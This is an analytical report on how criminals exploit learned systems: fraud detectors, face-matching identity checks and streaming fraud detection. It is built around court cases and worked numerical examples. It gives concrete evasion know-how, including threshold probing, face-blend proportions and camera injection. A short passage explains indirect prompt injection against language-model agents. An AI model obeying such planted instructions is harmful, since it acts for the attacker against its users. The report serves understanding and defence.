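# How criminals exploit the weaknesses of learned systems in security, fraud detection and automated decisions

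## How learned systems make decisions and where they can be attacked

Banks, mail services, advertising networks and online marketplaces handle far more payments, messages and accounts than people could check by hand, so they leave most of the checking to software. Some of that software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "stop any transfer above 10,000 euros". For a learned system, developers collect past cases, usually with a note of which ones turned out to be fraudulent, and a training procedure fits a decision rule to them. The fitted rule can use combinations of signs that no programmer would have thought of. It also contains unintended errors, and anyone who profits from a wrong decision has a reason to look for them.

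Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. A crime belongs to this subject if the offender gets money, goods or access because a learned system misjudged an input. For example, a swindler might use a generated face to pass a bank's automated identity check. Crimes that only use AI as a tool to deceive a person, such as having a chatbot write love letters to a widower, fall outside the subject. So does breaking into the bank's servers to change a balance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes attacks that exploit the statistical nature of a model from conventional attacks on the computers around it.

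### Features, scores and thresholds

A detector turns each case into a list of numbers called features. For a card payment, these might include the amount, the hour, and whether the customer has used this device before. The model combines the features into a single score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any case that scores above it or passes the case to a human reviewer.

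Any threshold trades false alarms (honest cases the detector stops) against missed cases (fraud it lets through). Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fraud while wrongly stopping 1 percent of the honest payments. It stops 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, or about eleven honest payments for every fraudulent one. A higher threshold would stop fewer honest payments but let more fraud through. Vassilev and colleagues point out that security work demands very low rates of both errors at once, and that trying to meet all such demands makes models more vulnerable to attack. To keep the business running, an operator has to accept a range of scores that nobody checks closely, and careful offenders try to stay within it.

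Training methods also have a weakness. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data-mining methods assume the source of the data does not react to the data miner. This is true of weather, but fraudsters and spammers change their behaviour to get past a detector, so it can lose accuracy quickly once it goes into service.

### The loop and its openings

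Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control through feedback, and a fraud detector is a cybernetic system in this sense. It computes a score from a payment's features, compares the score with a threshold, and approves or refuses the payment. Complaints, refunds and reviewers' verdicts then become labelled cases for the next round of training. Outsiders supply much of the data that enters this loop and can observe part of its output.

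In evasion, the offender supplies false input at the sensing stage by changing a payment, message or file so that the finished model misjudges it. The model itself is not altered. Poisoning corrupts the learning stage through false data or false feedback. For example, if a spammer gets enough junk mail marked as harmless, the next version of the filter may let similar mail through.

Attackers can probe a system to learn from its decisions. Each approval or refusal reveals a little about the rule behind it, and an attacker who collects enough of them can build a surrogate model, an imitation of the target on which to prepare attacks. A more recent weakness, indirect prompt injection, affects systems in which a language model makes the decisions. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, advertisement or message that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. The model may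 follow them because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as sending mail or making payments.

Offenders combine these methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that copying a model is often a step towards other attacks and seldom the goal. The offender also works in a loop, trying something, seeing whether it works and adjusting.

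### Evasion, stated formally

Write x for the features of a case as the offender would naturally present it, s(x) for its score and t for the threshold. Let d be a change to those features, c(d) the cost of making it and B the offender's budget. Evasion then means finding a change d that meets three conditions:

- c(d) ≤ B
- s(x + d) < t
- x + d still serves the offender's purpose

The attacker's cost of changing an input may be money, effort or the risk of arrest. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) uses a simple version, c(d) = a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + …, where dᵢ is the change in feature i and aᵢ is the cost per unit of that change.

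An invented bank shows how the conditions interact. Its detector computes

z = −4 + 0.4 × (amount in hundreds of euros) + 2.0 if the device is new + 1.5 if the address is foreign

and turns z into a score with the logistic function, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 exactly when z is zero. The bank blocks every payment that scores 0.5 or more. A thief abroad has stolen card details and wants to spend 600 euros from a laptop that the bank has never encountered.

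| Payment | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 euros, new device, foreign address | 1.9 | 0.87 | blocked |
| 300 euros, new device, foreign address | 0.7 | 0.67 | blocked |
| 120 euros, new device, foreign address | −0.02 | 0.495 | passes |
| 600 euros, victim's device, foreign address | −0.1 | 0.48 | passes |
| 600 euros, victim's device and location | −1.6 | 0.17 | passes |

Halving the amount costs the thief 300 euros and still doesn't get the payment through. To get through by changing only the amount, the thief has to stay under 125 euros, and could then try five payments of 120. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi and colleagues' paper, describes how fraudsters who discover that one huge transaction attracts attention switch to smaller, more frequent ones. A detector that counted recent payments would detect the switch, but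 the invented bank has no such feature.

Appearing to use the victim's device and location works much better. Suppose imitating the device costs the thief 60 euros and imitating the location costs 5. The cheapest successful change is then to imitate only the device, which costs 60 euros and gives a score of 0.48. That is close to the threshold, so a thief who doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies may spend another 5 euros to imitate the location too, which lowers the score to 0.17. Research on evasion includes both strategies, with some methods looking for the smallest change that produces an error and others for the change that makes the model most confident in its error.

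A payment of 600 euros from the real customer, at home on the usual device, has the same features as the thief's payment in the last row, so it also scores 0.17. No threshold can separate the two. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would block the customer as well as the thief, so the bank needs another signal that is harder for the thief to imitate.

### Why fraud and malware differ from image noise

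Much of the public knowledge about evasion comes from experiments on images. Images are easy to alter without defeating the offender's purpose, because the picture only has to look the same to a person and almost any pixel can take almost any value. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and it identified 98.63 percent of them correctly. They then used full knowledge of the network to calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel to increase the network's error. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.15 per pixel cut accuracy to 32.47 percent, and changes of at most 0.30 cut it to 0.41 percent.

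Hummel and colleagues also trained a spam detector for text messages. They made mild edits to a few spam messages by swapping characters, adding spaces or adding a polite closing phrase, but none of the edits made spam pass as legitimate. This is weak evidence that text detectors are robust, because the researchers fixed the text edits in advance, whereas they had optimised the pixel changes against their network. Still, it suggests that results on images may not predict results on other kinds of data.

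In fraud and malware, an altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose, which limits the changes an attacker can make. A payment of zero euros would always pass the invented bank's detector but earn nothing. The arithmetic also permits a device that is 40 percent new, which no real device can be. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, give the example of malware, which has to keep its intrusive function after the attacker has altered the code. Vassilev and colleagues report that when researchers applied image methods to network traffic and phishing detection, the methods produced combinations of features that no real traffic or web page could have. Even a feasible combination is only a list of numbers, so the attacker still has to build a working program that produces it.

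In another respect, the fraudster has more freedom than the image researcher, because nobody compares the altered payment with the original to check that they look alike. The fraudster can make changes as large and crude as they like, provided that the money arrives.

### Attacking a model from outside

The thief in the example knew the bank's formula. Real offenders usually have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and observe decisions, as any customer of a bank or mail service can, but cannot see the model. Biggio and Roli caution that an attacker with black-box access still knows what the system is for, can guess roughly what data its developers used, and has some idea which changes to an input could matter. Full knowledge of the model and its training data is called white-box access, and researchers use it mainly to measure the worst that could happen.

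Dalvi and colleagues had assumed an opponent who knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker needs to find out. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented bank does, they found efficient methods for learning enough from the outside and tested those methods on real spam data.

The invented bank shows how little an attacker needs to know. It accepts payments of up to 1,000 euros from a known device at home, 500 euros from a new device at home and 625 euros from a known device abroad. A new device therefore lowers the limit by 500 euros, and a foreign address lowers it by 375. An outsider who has found those three limits can work out the fourth, 125 euros for a new device abroad, without testing it or learning any score. By halving the range of possible amounts at each attempt, the outsider can locate one limit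 to within 10 euros in seven attempts.

Real detectors have many more features, and their boundaries are rarely straight. For these more complicated models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the model's scores from harder ones that use only its final decisions, and they report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Whether an attacker can make that many depends on the setting. An online image service may accept a thousand pictures without objection, but a card issuer would cancel a stolen card long before the thousandth trial payment.

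Attackers can get around this limit by training a surrogate, a model that imitates the target. The attacker gathers data similar to what the target learned from, labels it with the target's own decisions where those are available, and trains the surrogate on it. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate and can experiment on it in private for as long as necessary before trying the result on the real system. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers trained a model to mimic the email protection of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from it to get past the original.

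Attacks carry over because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries, so an input that one model misclassifies will often fool another. This doesn't always work, and according to research that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Vassilev and colleagues also cite proofs that queries can't produce an exact copy of a model, and that extracting even a copy with equivalent behaviour is, in general, computationally impractical. These proofs offer operators only limited reassurance, because a thief just needs an imitation that makes the same mistake as the original in one profitable case.

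### From spam filters to the NIST taxonomy

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on attacking learned systems to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues and then Lowd and Meek showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Many accounts date the field from the early 2010s, when image-recognition networks turned out to be easy to fool, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

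Spammers learned to evade filters without the help of research papers. According to Biggio and Roli, they misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded by recording signatures of known spam pictures and extracting the text from new ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, which made them resemble CAPTCHAs, the distorted puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. The next filters learned the visual traits of spam pictures. Image spam has since declined, though spammers moved on to other tricks. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers who only react will always be unprepared for the next trick, and that they should simulate attacks on their own systems before release.

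In 2013 two groups of researchers, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently found a general method for making a model err. Using their access to the model, they calculated how its output responds to each input number and changed the input step by step towards the error they wanted. Szegedy's group applied this to networks that classify images and found that changes too small for a person to notice could be enough to cause an error. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer.

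The NIST taxonomy standardizes the vocabulary of a literature that has grown quickly. Its March 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include availability breakdown, which makes a system useless to everyone; privacy compromise, which extracts secrets; and integrity violation, which makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's limits. Crime for profit mostly aims at integrity, because a fraudster wants the bank to keep working normally but make one wrong decision.

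On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI".

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues describe many proposed defences that stronger attacks soon broke, including thirteen that a single team defeated. They name three defences against evasion that have held up better. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter a decision. Each reduces accuracy or requires a great deal of computation, and verification is hard to apply to large models. In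 June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model for AI that relies on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

### Three grades of evidence

Accounts of attacks on learned systems mix court cases, sightings and laboratory work, which are easy to confuse. In this report, a proven crime is one that a court has established or the defendant has admitted in a plea. A charge alone is not enough. An observed attempt is an attack that someone has seen in use but whose success nobody has confirmed. A test is an attack that researchers carried out.

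The Proofpoint evasion was a test, and Vassilev and colleagues say that it and similar demonstrations led to no attacks in the wild. Their taxonomy also describes a study of real attempts, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Uncertain cases went to human analysts, so these pages had confused the model but had not necessarily got past the company.

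## Identity checks beaten with altered faces and replaced cameras

A bank that opens accounts online has to verify its customers' identities without meeting them. Many banks do this through a phone app, as part of their "know your customer" (KYC) checks. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card and takes a selfie, and a learned system compares the two faces. ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, added selfies to its sign-up process in 2015. According to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*, new customers also had to transfer one cent through iDEAL, a Dutch system for paying from an existing bank account. The payment was further evidence of identity, because another bank had presumably already checked who owned that account.

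In 2025 one man used altered selfies to open dozens of accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The year before, a member of the Dutch parliament had asked about press reports that hackers were copying people's faces and stealing from their bank accounts. Finance minister Van Weyenberg answered in May 2024 that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to the parliamentary record, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024).

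### The Amsterdam accounts

The man, aged 34, started with other people's identity documents. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, which covers a court hearing in March 2026, reports that some came from social media and others from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a website for private sales, and sent copies of their papers for "verification". The flat did not exist, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks. Brightside, a company that sells security training, adds older data breaches as a third source in *Deepfake Bank Fraud*. The names and personal details belonged to real people, so a search for invented identities would have found nothing wrong.

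He then applied through the bank's app, where software compared the photograph on the document with a selfie. DutchNews.nl wrote that he doctored images of his own face, while a Dutch newspaper wrote that he edited photographs of existing people. Both descriptions fit a blend of two faces, and Brightside reports that he merged his own features with the photograph on each document. Patishman, an executive at the identity-verification company Regula, also says he altered the selfie. The man therefore left the document photograph unchanged and edited his own picture until the two were similar enough.

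Sources also differ on the number of accounts. Coverage of the March hearing gives 46, while Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a report on the verdict by the broadcaster NOS, gives 47. The later number is probably more accurate, because in March the court ordered further investigation instead of giving judgment, as iProov reported, and the bank's claim seems to have grown since then. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation, but the court awarded just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

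That award comes to less than €300 per account, but the bank's own loss was a small part of the harm. Criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, among other things, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). In this fraud, a caller poses as a bank employee and persuades the victim to move money. The caller needs an account to receive it, preferably in the name of someone uninvolved in the crime. Security cameras also recorded the man depositing large amounts of cash, which prosecutors linked to money laundering.

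One careless application exposed the scheme after several months. It combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face, and ABN AMRO began an investigation that uncovered the other accounts. Brightside says a human reviewer spotted the mismatch, while iProov credits the bank's "team". The border check mentioned in other reports of the discovery came later, after the bank had found the fraud. Border police stopped the man and saw him deleting the messaging app Telegram from his phone. In his car they found envelopes with debit cards and PINs, along with dozens of fake identity documents. They also found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get around the bank's security. According to Brightside, he used the chatbot for research and made the faces with other software.

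In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. Prosecutors pointed to photographs and documents on his phone and to transfers he had made to some of the accounts. The Amsterdam District Court found him guilty on 17 June 2026. It gave him the prison term that prosecutors had asked for, two and a half years with six months suspended. The conviction established the fraud, but many details of the method come from the prosecution and from companies that sell protection against it.

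### What a face match measures

A face match starts by turning each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers. Google researchers Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) described an influential way to do this in *FaceNet*. They trained a network on sets of three photographs, two of the same person and one of somebody else, adjusting it until the two vectors for the same person were closer to each other than to the third. The trained network could describe any face with 128 numbers, including faces that were not in its training data.

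Software commonly measures how close two vectors are by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two photographs of one person never give exactly 1, because age, lighting, glasses and camera angle change the vector slightly. The operator therefore sets a threshold and accepts any pair that scores above it. Unlike a high score in the fraud systems described earlier, a high face-match score lets the applicant in.

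To choose the threshold, developers compare many photographs of different people and count how often two strangers pass as one person. If that happens once in 10,000 comparisons, a thief who finds a passport and submits an unaltered selfie has one chance in 10,000 of passing. The error rate doesn't measure the chances of someone who prepares a selfie to resemble the passport photograph, because it comes from photographs of people who were not trying to cause an error. Dalvi and colleagues made almost the same complaint about data mining in 2004.

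### Why a blended face matches two people

Take the vectors of two strangers, a for the offender and b for the victim, and scale both to length 1. Suppose their similarity is 0.1 and the bank accepts anything above 0.4. Now average the two vectors and scale the result back to length 1:

m = (a + b) / |a + b|

The squared length of a + b is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. The similarity between m and a is therefore (1 + 0.1) / √2.2 = √0.55, or about 0.74, and by symmetry m is equally similar to b. The blend passes as either person by a wide margin, although the similarity between the two people is only 0.1.

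An equal blend is more than the offender needs. The table gives the similarities for other mixtures of the same two vectors.

| Victim's share of the blend | Similarity to victim | Similarity to offender | Passes as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 | offender only |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.97 | offender only |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.93 | both |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | both |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.47 | both |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.33 | victim only |

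A blend needs just over a quarter of the victim's face to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold above 0.74 would stop the equal blend, but it might also reject a real customer whose passport photograph is eight years old, and the 70 percent blend would still pass. Vectors with many entries can point in so many directions that those of two strangers tend to be almost at right angles. An equal blend therefore falls only about 45 degrees from each, and a threshold of 0.4 accepts anything within about 66 degrees.

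Real offenders blend photographs rather than vectors, so the network may place the result some distance from the average of the two faces. Even so, when Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni blended photographs of pairs of people in *The Magic Passport* (2014), commercial face-matching software accepted the result for both. They were worried about border control, because two people can travel on one genuine passport if the passport office prints a blended photograph in it.

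The Amsterdam fraud reversed this arrangement. The document photograph was fixed, and the blended picture was the selfie, which only had to match the victim. By the arithmetic above, a straight copy of the victim's face would have scored higher than any mixture. The reports don't explain why the man kept part of his own face. One plausible reason is that a real selfie supplies natural light, a suitable pose and an ordinary background, and Patishman describes a live person in front of the camera whose selfie was then digitally altered. A blend could also have helped him later. ABN AMRO's original selfie service let existing customers confirm their identity with a new selfie. If a bank compares that new selfie with the first one, an offender whose own face is half of the stored picture can pass without any editing.

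The failed application is consistent with this way of comparing faces. Cosine similarity reduces the comparison to one number, and a high enough number counts as a match, even if the document belongs to a woman and the selfie looks like a man. iProov writes that the software had blended the woman's eyes and mouth into his face "but not convincingly enough". The image still passed the face match, although a person could see the problem at once.

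Reports on the Amsterdam case don't give a success rate, because they count the accounts he opened but not the applications that failed. According to iProov, Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a similar scheme, in which 44 bank account applications were made with 21 stolen identity cards and about 30 succeeded. The group had allegedly merged their own faces with the photographs on the cards. If the police figures are right, roughly two in three of the known applications succeeded, but the arrests don't prove the allegations, and there may be other applications the police did not find.

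### Checking for a live person

A face match shows only that two pictures look alike, so a thief may pass it by holding a printed photograph of the victim in front of the phone. Banks and other services therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

Passive liveness checks examine the picture for signs of paper, a screen or a mask, such as a flat surface, a visible edge or the ripple pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. Active checks require the applicant to blink, nod or turn their head, or they flash coloured light from the phone's screen and look for its reflection on the skin. Random instructions make it harder to reuse an old recording. A check that picks three gestures in order from a list of four, with repeats allowed, has 64 possible sequences, but an attacker needs only four short clips if software can join them smoothly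 in the required order.

Liveness tests can show that the pixels reaching the software look like a live face, but they assume that a camera has just captured those pixels. In a presentation attack, the camera works normally and the offender puts a false object in front of it, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In a camera injection attack, the offender replaces the camera's picture with prepared video as it passes through the phone's operating system and the bank's app on its way to the bank's server. Checks that look for paper, screens or masks don't detect this because none of them is in the scene.

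It isn't clear which of these weaknesses the Amsterdam man used. iProov blames the lack of "advanced liveness detection" at ABN AMRO, and Brightside gives a similar explanation, but both acknowledge that public reports don't establish whether he uploaded the altered selfies or injected them. Without that detail, nobody outside the case can tell whether the bank had a liveness check that failed or no effective check.

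### The Shanghai invoices

A Chinese case from 2018 to 2020 shows camera injection more clearly. According to press reports in 2021, two people in Shanghai bought high-resolution photographs and the matching personal details on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into short videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They then used a modified phone to send these videos to a government identity check in place of the camera's picture. The check accepted the videos, which let the pair act in the tax system under other people's identities.

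The method defeated each part of the check separately. The photographs showed the right people, so they passed the face match without any blending. The animation supplied the gestures for the liveness check, and the modified phone avoided the physical traces that a screen held up to the lens would have left. None of this required knowledge of the face-recognition model, since anyone who goes through the check can learn which gestures it requires.

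The purpose was to issue false tax invoices through shell companies. A business that buys such an invoice can record an expense it never had and pay less tax. The press put the value of the invoices at 500 million yuan, or about 76 million dollars. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public collection of attacks on AI systems, also recorded the case, but its entry lists a similar sum as money the two people collected.

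The evidence supports the press version. A buyer who wants a false invoice only to reduce a tax bill has no reason to pay more than the tax it saves, and sellers normally charge a small percentage of the invoice's face value. At a hypothetical rate of 2 percent, invoices with a total face value of 76 million dollars would have brought in about 1.5 million dollars. The tax authority's loss would depend on how many buyers used the invoices and at what tax rate. The 76 million dollars is therefore the total face value of the invoices, and the income of the two people remains unknown.

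The 2021 coverage reported a prosecution but no verdict, so this case is less well established than the Amsterdam one, though its technical account is more complete.

### Live face swaps and tools for sale

The Shanghai videos had to be ready before the check began. Newer software can replace one face with another while the camera is running, so the offender can perform whatever gesture the check requires. iProov's attack team tested this approach on mobile identity checks, and MITRE added the test to its collection in 2025. The team took pictures of a target from social media, put the target's face over that of a live operator and fed the result to the phone in place of the camera picture. This got past the face match and both passive and active liveness checks.

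The test shows that the attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it would succeed, because it was a demonstration by a skilled team rather than a sample of attempts, and because iProov sells a product meant to stop such attacks. *Beyond frictionless KYC*, from Keesing Technologies, also a vendor, mentions a comparable demonstration at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, where a specialist from TD Bank showed how cheap AI tools and webcam plug-ins can get past live identity checks. That demonstration carries a little more weight than a vendor's own because a bank employee gave it.

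Criminals can buy similar tools. Axios' *Dark web AI defeats human verification on crypto exchanges* (2024) reported on one that the security company Cato Networks described in October 2024. Its sellers offered it to money launderers, who wanted new accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges because security teams keep closing their old ones. The tool makes a false document, such as a passport, for a person who doesn't exist, then makes photographs or video of the same face for the selfie check. Because the attacker supplies both the document and the selfie, the faces match. There is also no real victim who might notice the fraud and complain to the exchange. The sale of the tool is well documented, but this doesn't show how many accounts its buyers opened.

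Brightside, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that sellers advertise stolen face data, deepfake generators and virtual-camera software on roughly two dozen Telegram channels, and name well-known banks and exchanges as targets. These advertisements count as observed attempts at most, because sellers of criminal tools have good reason to exaggerate and buyers who are cheated have little legal recourse.

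In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a suspect over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people, so at least eight of the attempts must have repeated an earlier target. An attacker might target the same person again after learning from a refusal, or to open several accounts in the same name. The total covers all the alleged attempts, not only successful ones.

The most dramatic growth figures come from companies that sell defences. iProov reports that injection attacks on iPhones and other iOS devices rose 1,151 percent year on year in the second half of 2025. Without the earlier number, that could mean a rise from 20 attacks to 250 or from 20,000 to 250,000. The figure also counts only attacks that iProov's detectors flagged among its own customers. Brightside, itself a vendor, advises readers to treat such statistics only as a sign of direction, and notes that the companies have a commercial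 reason to make the threat look large. Interpol, which does not sell defences, provides less precise evidence. Its March 2026 fraud assessment, cited by Keesing Technologies, says member countries report an increase in synthetic identity fraud that uses AI.

### Reading the document's chip

Most of the Amsterdam man's materials were copies. A tenant who sends a photograph of a passport reveals the name, the number and the printed picture, but not the contents of the chip inside. The chip in modern passports and many identity cards holds a digital copy of the holder's photograph and a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone held against the document can read both. If anyone has changed the stored photograph, the signature no longer matches, and a forger cannot make a new one without the state's secret key.

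Compulsory chip reading would have made the fake rental advertisement far less useful, because the offender would have needed the documents themselves. It would also block the tool that Cato Networks described, since no state has signed a passport for an invented person. The check verifies a signature, which is either valid or invalid, instead of relying on a learned system whose score an attacker could push over a threshold.

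A thief with a stolen passport can get around the chip check by presenting the genuine chip and submitting a blended selfie. So can a person whose passport office accepted a blended photograph, because the state will then have signed that photograph. Some customers have documents without a chip or phones that can't read one. If the bank lets them use photographs instead, offenders can choose that option too. The benefit of checking chips therefore depends on how strictly the bank handles these exceptions.

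### Establishing where the picture came from

Chip reading secures one side of the comparison. To secure the selfie, the phone can sign the camera's data. The bank's server sends a random number, and protected hardware in the phone signs the picture together with that number. An old recording fails because its number is wrong, and injected video fails if the signature is made close enough to the camera sensor. Many apps use a weaker version, in which the phone certifies that its operating system and the app are unmodified. This is meant to detect altered phones of the kind the Shanghai pair used. Identity checks in a web browser are harder to protect, because a laptop may accept pictures from many kinds of external camera.

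A valid signature shows that a camera took the picture, but an attacker can still point that camera at a high-quality screen instead of a person. Signatures still help the bank because they force the attacker back to presentation attacks like this one, for which independent measurements exist. In 2023 NIST published a test of 82 programs from 45 developers that look for such attacks in ordinary pictures, and performance varied widely with the kind of attack. A bank that reads only a vendor's average would miss this variation, and an attacker will use whichever method that vendor's product handles worst.

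Other software tries to recognise injected video from the picture itself or from irregularities in the way it arrives. The 2025 US federal identity guidelines require detection of injection attacks for higher levels of assurance, according to iProov, and a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, describes how to test it. iProov reasonably calls vendors' claims "marketing" if they lack accredited independent testing, but it gives no such test results for its own product in the same article. There are still few public independent comparisons of injection detectors, and a detector trained on last year's face-swapping software may do badly on this year's.

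In guidance published in August 2025, NIST reported that software working from a single photograph could detect up to 100 percent of blended photographs, with 1 percent false alarms, if it had trained on examples from the same blending program. For blends from unfamiliar programs, the detection rate could fall well below 40 percent. Software that also had a second, genuine photograph of the person was more consistent, detecting 72 to 90 percent of blends across different programs. The guidance mainly covers document photographs, so these figures apply only roughly to blended selfies. They suggest that detection benefits from comparison with a trustworthy picture, such as the one stored on the chip.

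### Human reviewers and repeated faces

Independent experiments suggest that having people check every application would still let some fraud through, even though the bank's investigation began with a mismatch that anyone could see. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers accepted 14 percent of fraudulent photographs, which showed other people and were not digitally blended. In *Fraudulent ID Using Face Morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017), people who had not been warned about blended faces very often accepted them. A short training session reduced the errors considerably, though individuals still differed a great deal. A smartphone's face recognition made mistakes at about the same rate as the trained people.

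A human reviewer is useful mainly because people and face-matching software make different mistakes. The software accepted a man's selfie with a woman's document, which a person would rarely do. But a person might accept a careful blend of two men's faces if the men were of similar age. Apparently nobody objected to the Amsterdam man's other selfies for months, whether or not anyone looked at them.

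Checking each application on its own also misses evidence that links them. The man submitted 47 selfies, and every one contained some of his own face. In the idealised example, if the offender and two victims all have a similarity of 0.1 to one another, an equal blend of the offender with one victim has a similarity of (1 + 3 × 0.1) / 2.2, or about 0.59, to an equal blend of him with the other. That is well above the threshold of 0.4, so comparing each new selfie with earlier ones would have connected the accounts, even though each selfie also matched its own document.

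The offender can respond by reducing his own share of each blended face. If each victim's share is 70 percent, the similarity between two blends drops to 0.29, and the search misses them. In this example the search works only while the offender's share is above about 38 percent. The search also flags honest customers. If strangers match by chance once in a million comparisons, searching five million existing customers produces about five innocent matches for every new applicant. Limiting the search to the latest 100,000 applications reduces that to one for every ten applicants, and would still catch an offender who opens dozens of accounts within a few months. The EU AI Act does not list ordinary one-to-one identity verification as a high-risk use, but a bank that wants to search its customers' faces in this way has to consider data-protection law as well.

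Banks can link applications by address or device without comparing faces. ABN AMRO sent out a debit card for each new account, and police found envelopes of these cards in one man's car. He or an accomplice must have had access to the places where the cards were delivered, and arranging 47 unconnected addresses takes far more work than editing 47 photographs.

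## Music royalties taken by staying below the fraud detector's threshold

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties by using streaming accounts in invented names to play songs he owned. He had as many as 10,000 active accounts, and opening each one required only an email address and a way to pay. To get past the services' fraud detection, he kept the number of plays on each song too low to attract attention.

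Federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. Their indictment quotes his emails at length (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, 2024). In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a term closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

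Smith's guilty plea proves the crime, but many details of the method come from the prosecutors' account. The amount taken is less certain. Prosecutors first alleged more than $10 million, and Smith had boasted of $12 million in an email. *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he agreed in the plea to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

### Why a fake listener earns more than it costs

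Streaming services generally put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to plays, so every fake play takes a little money from everyone else whose music is on the service. Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme had no real effect on artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The pool spread the loss so widely that an individual musician was unlikely to notice it and complain.

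The pool also made fake accounts profitable. In an October 2017 email to himself, Smith estimated that one account could play about 636 songs a day and that each play earned half a cent. At that rate, an account would earn about $95 a month, when an individual subscription in the United States cost about $10. Smith usually bought family plans, which cost less per person. Other subscribers' fees made up the difference. If a service passed each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, an account could never return more than it cost, so the fraud would work only with accounts that somebody else paid for.

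### Counting plays one song at a time

Streaming services publish little about how they detect fraud, but Smith's precautions show what he expected them to look for. He thought too many plays of one song would raise suspicion. He also connected his accounts through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from, because thousands of listeners at one home address would have looked just as suspicious.

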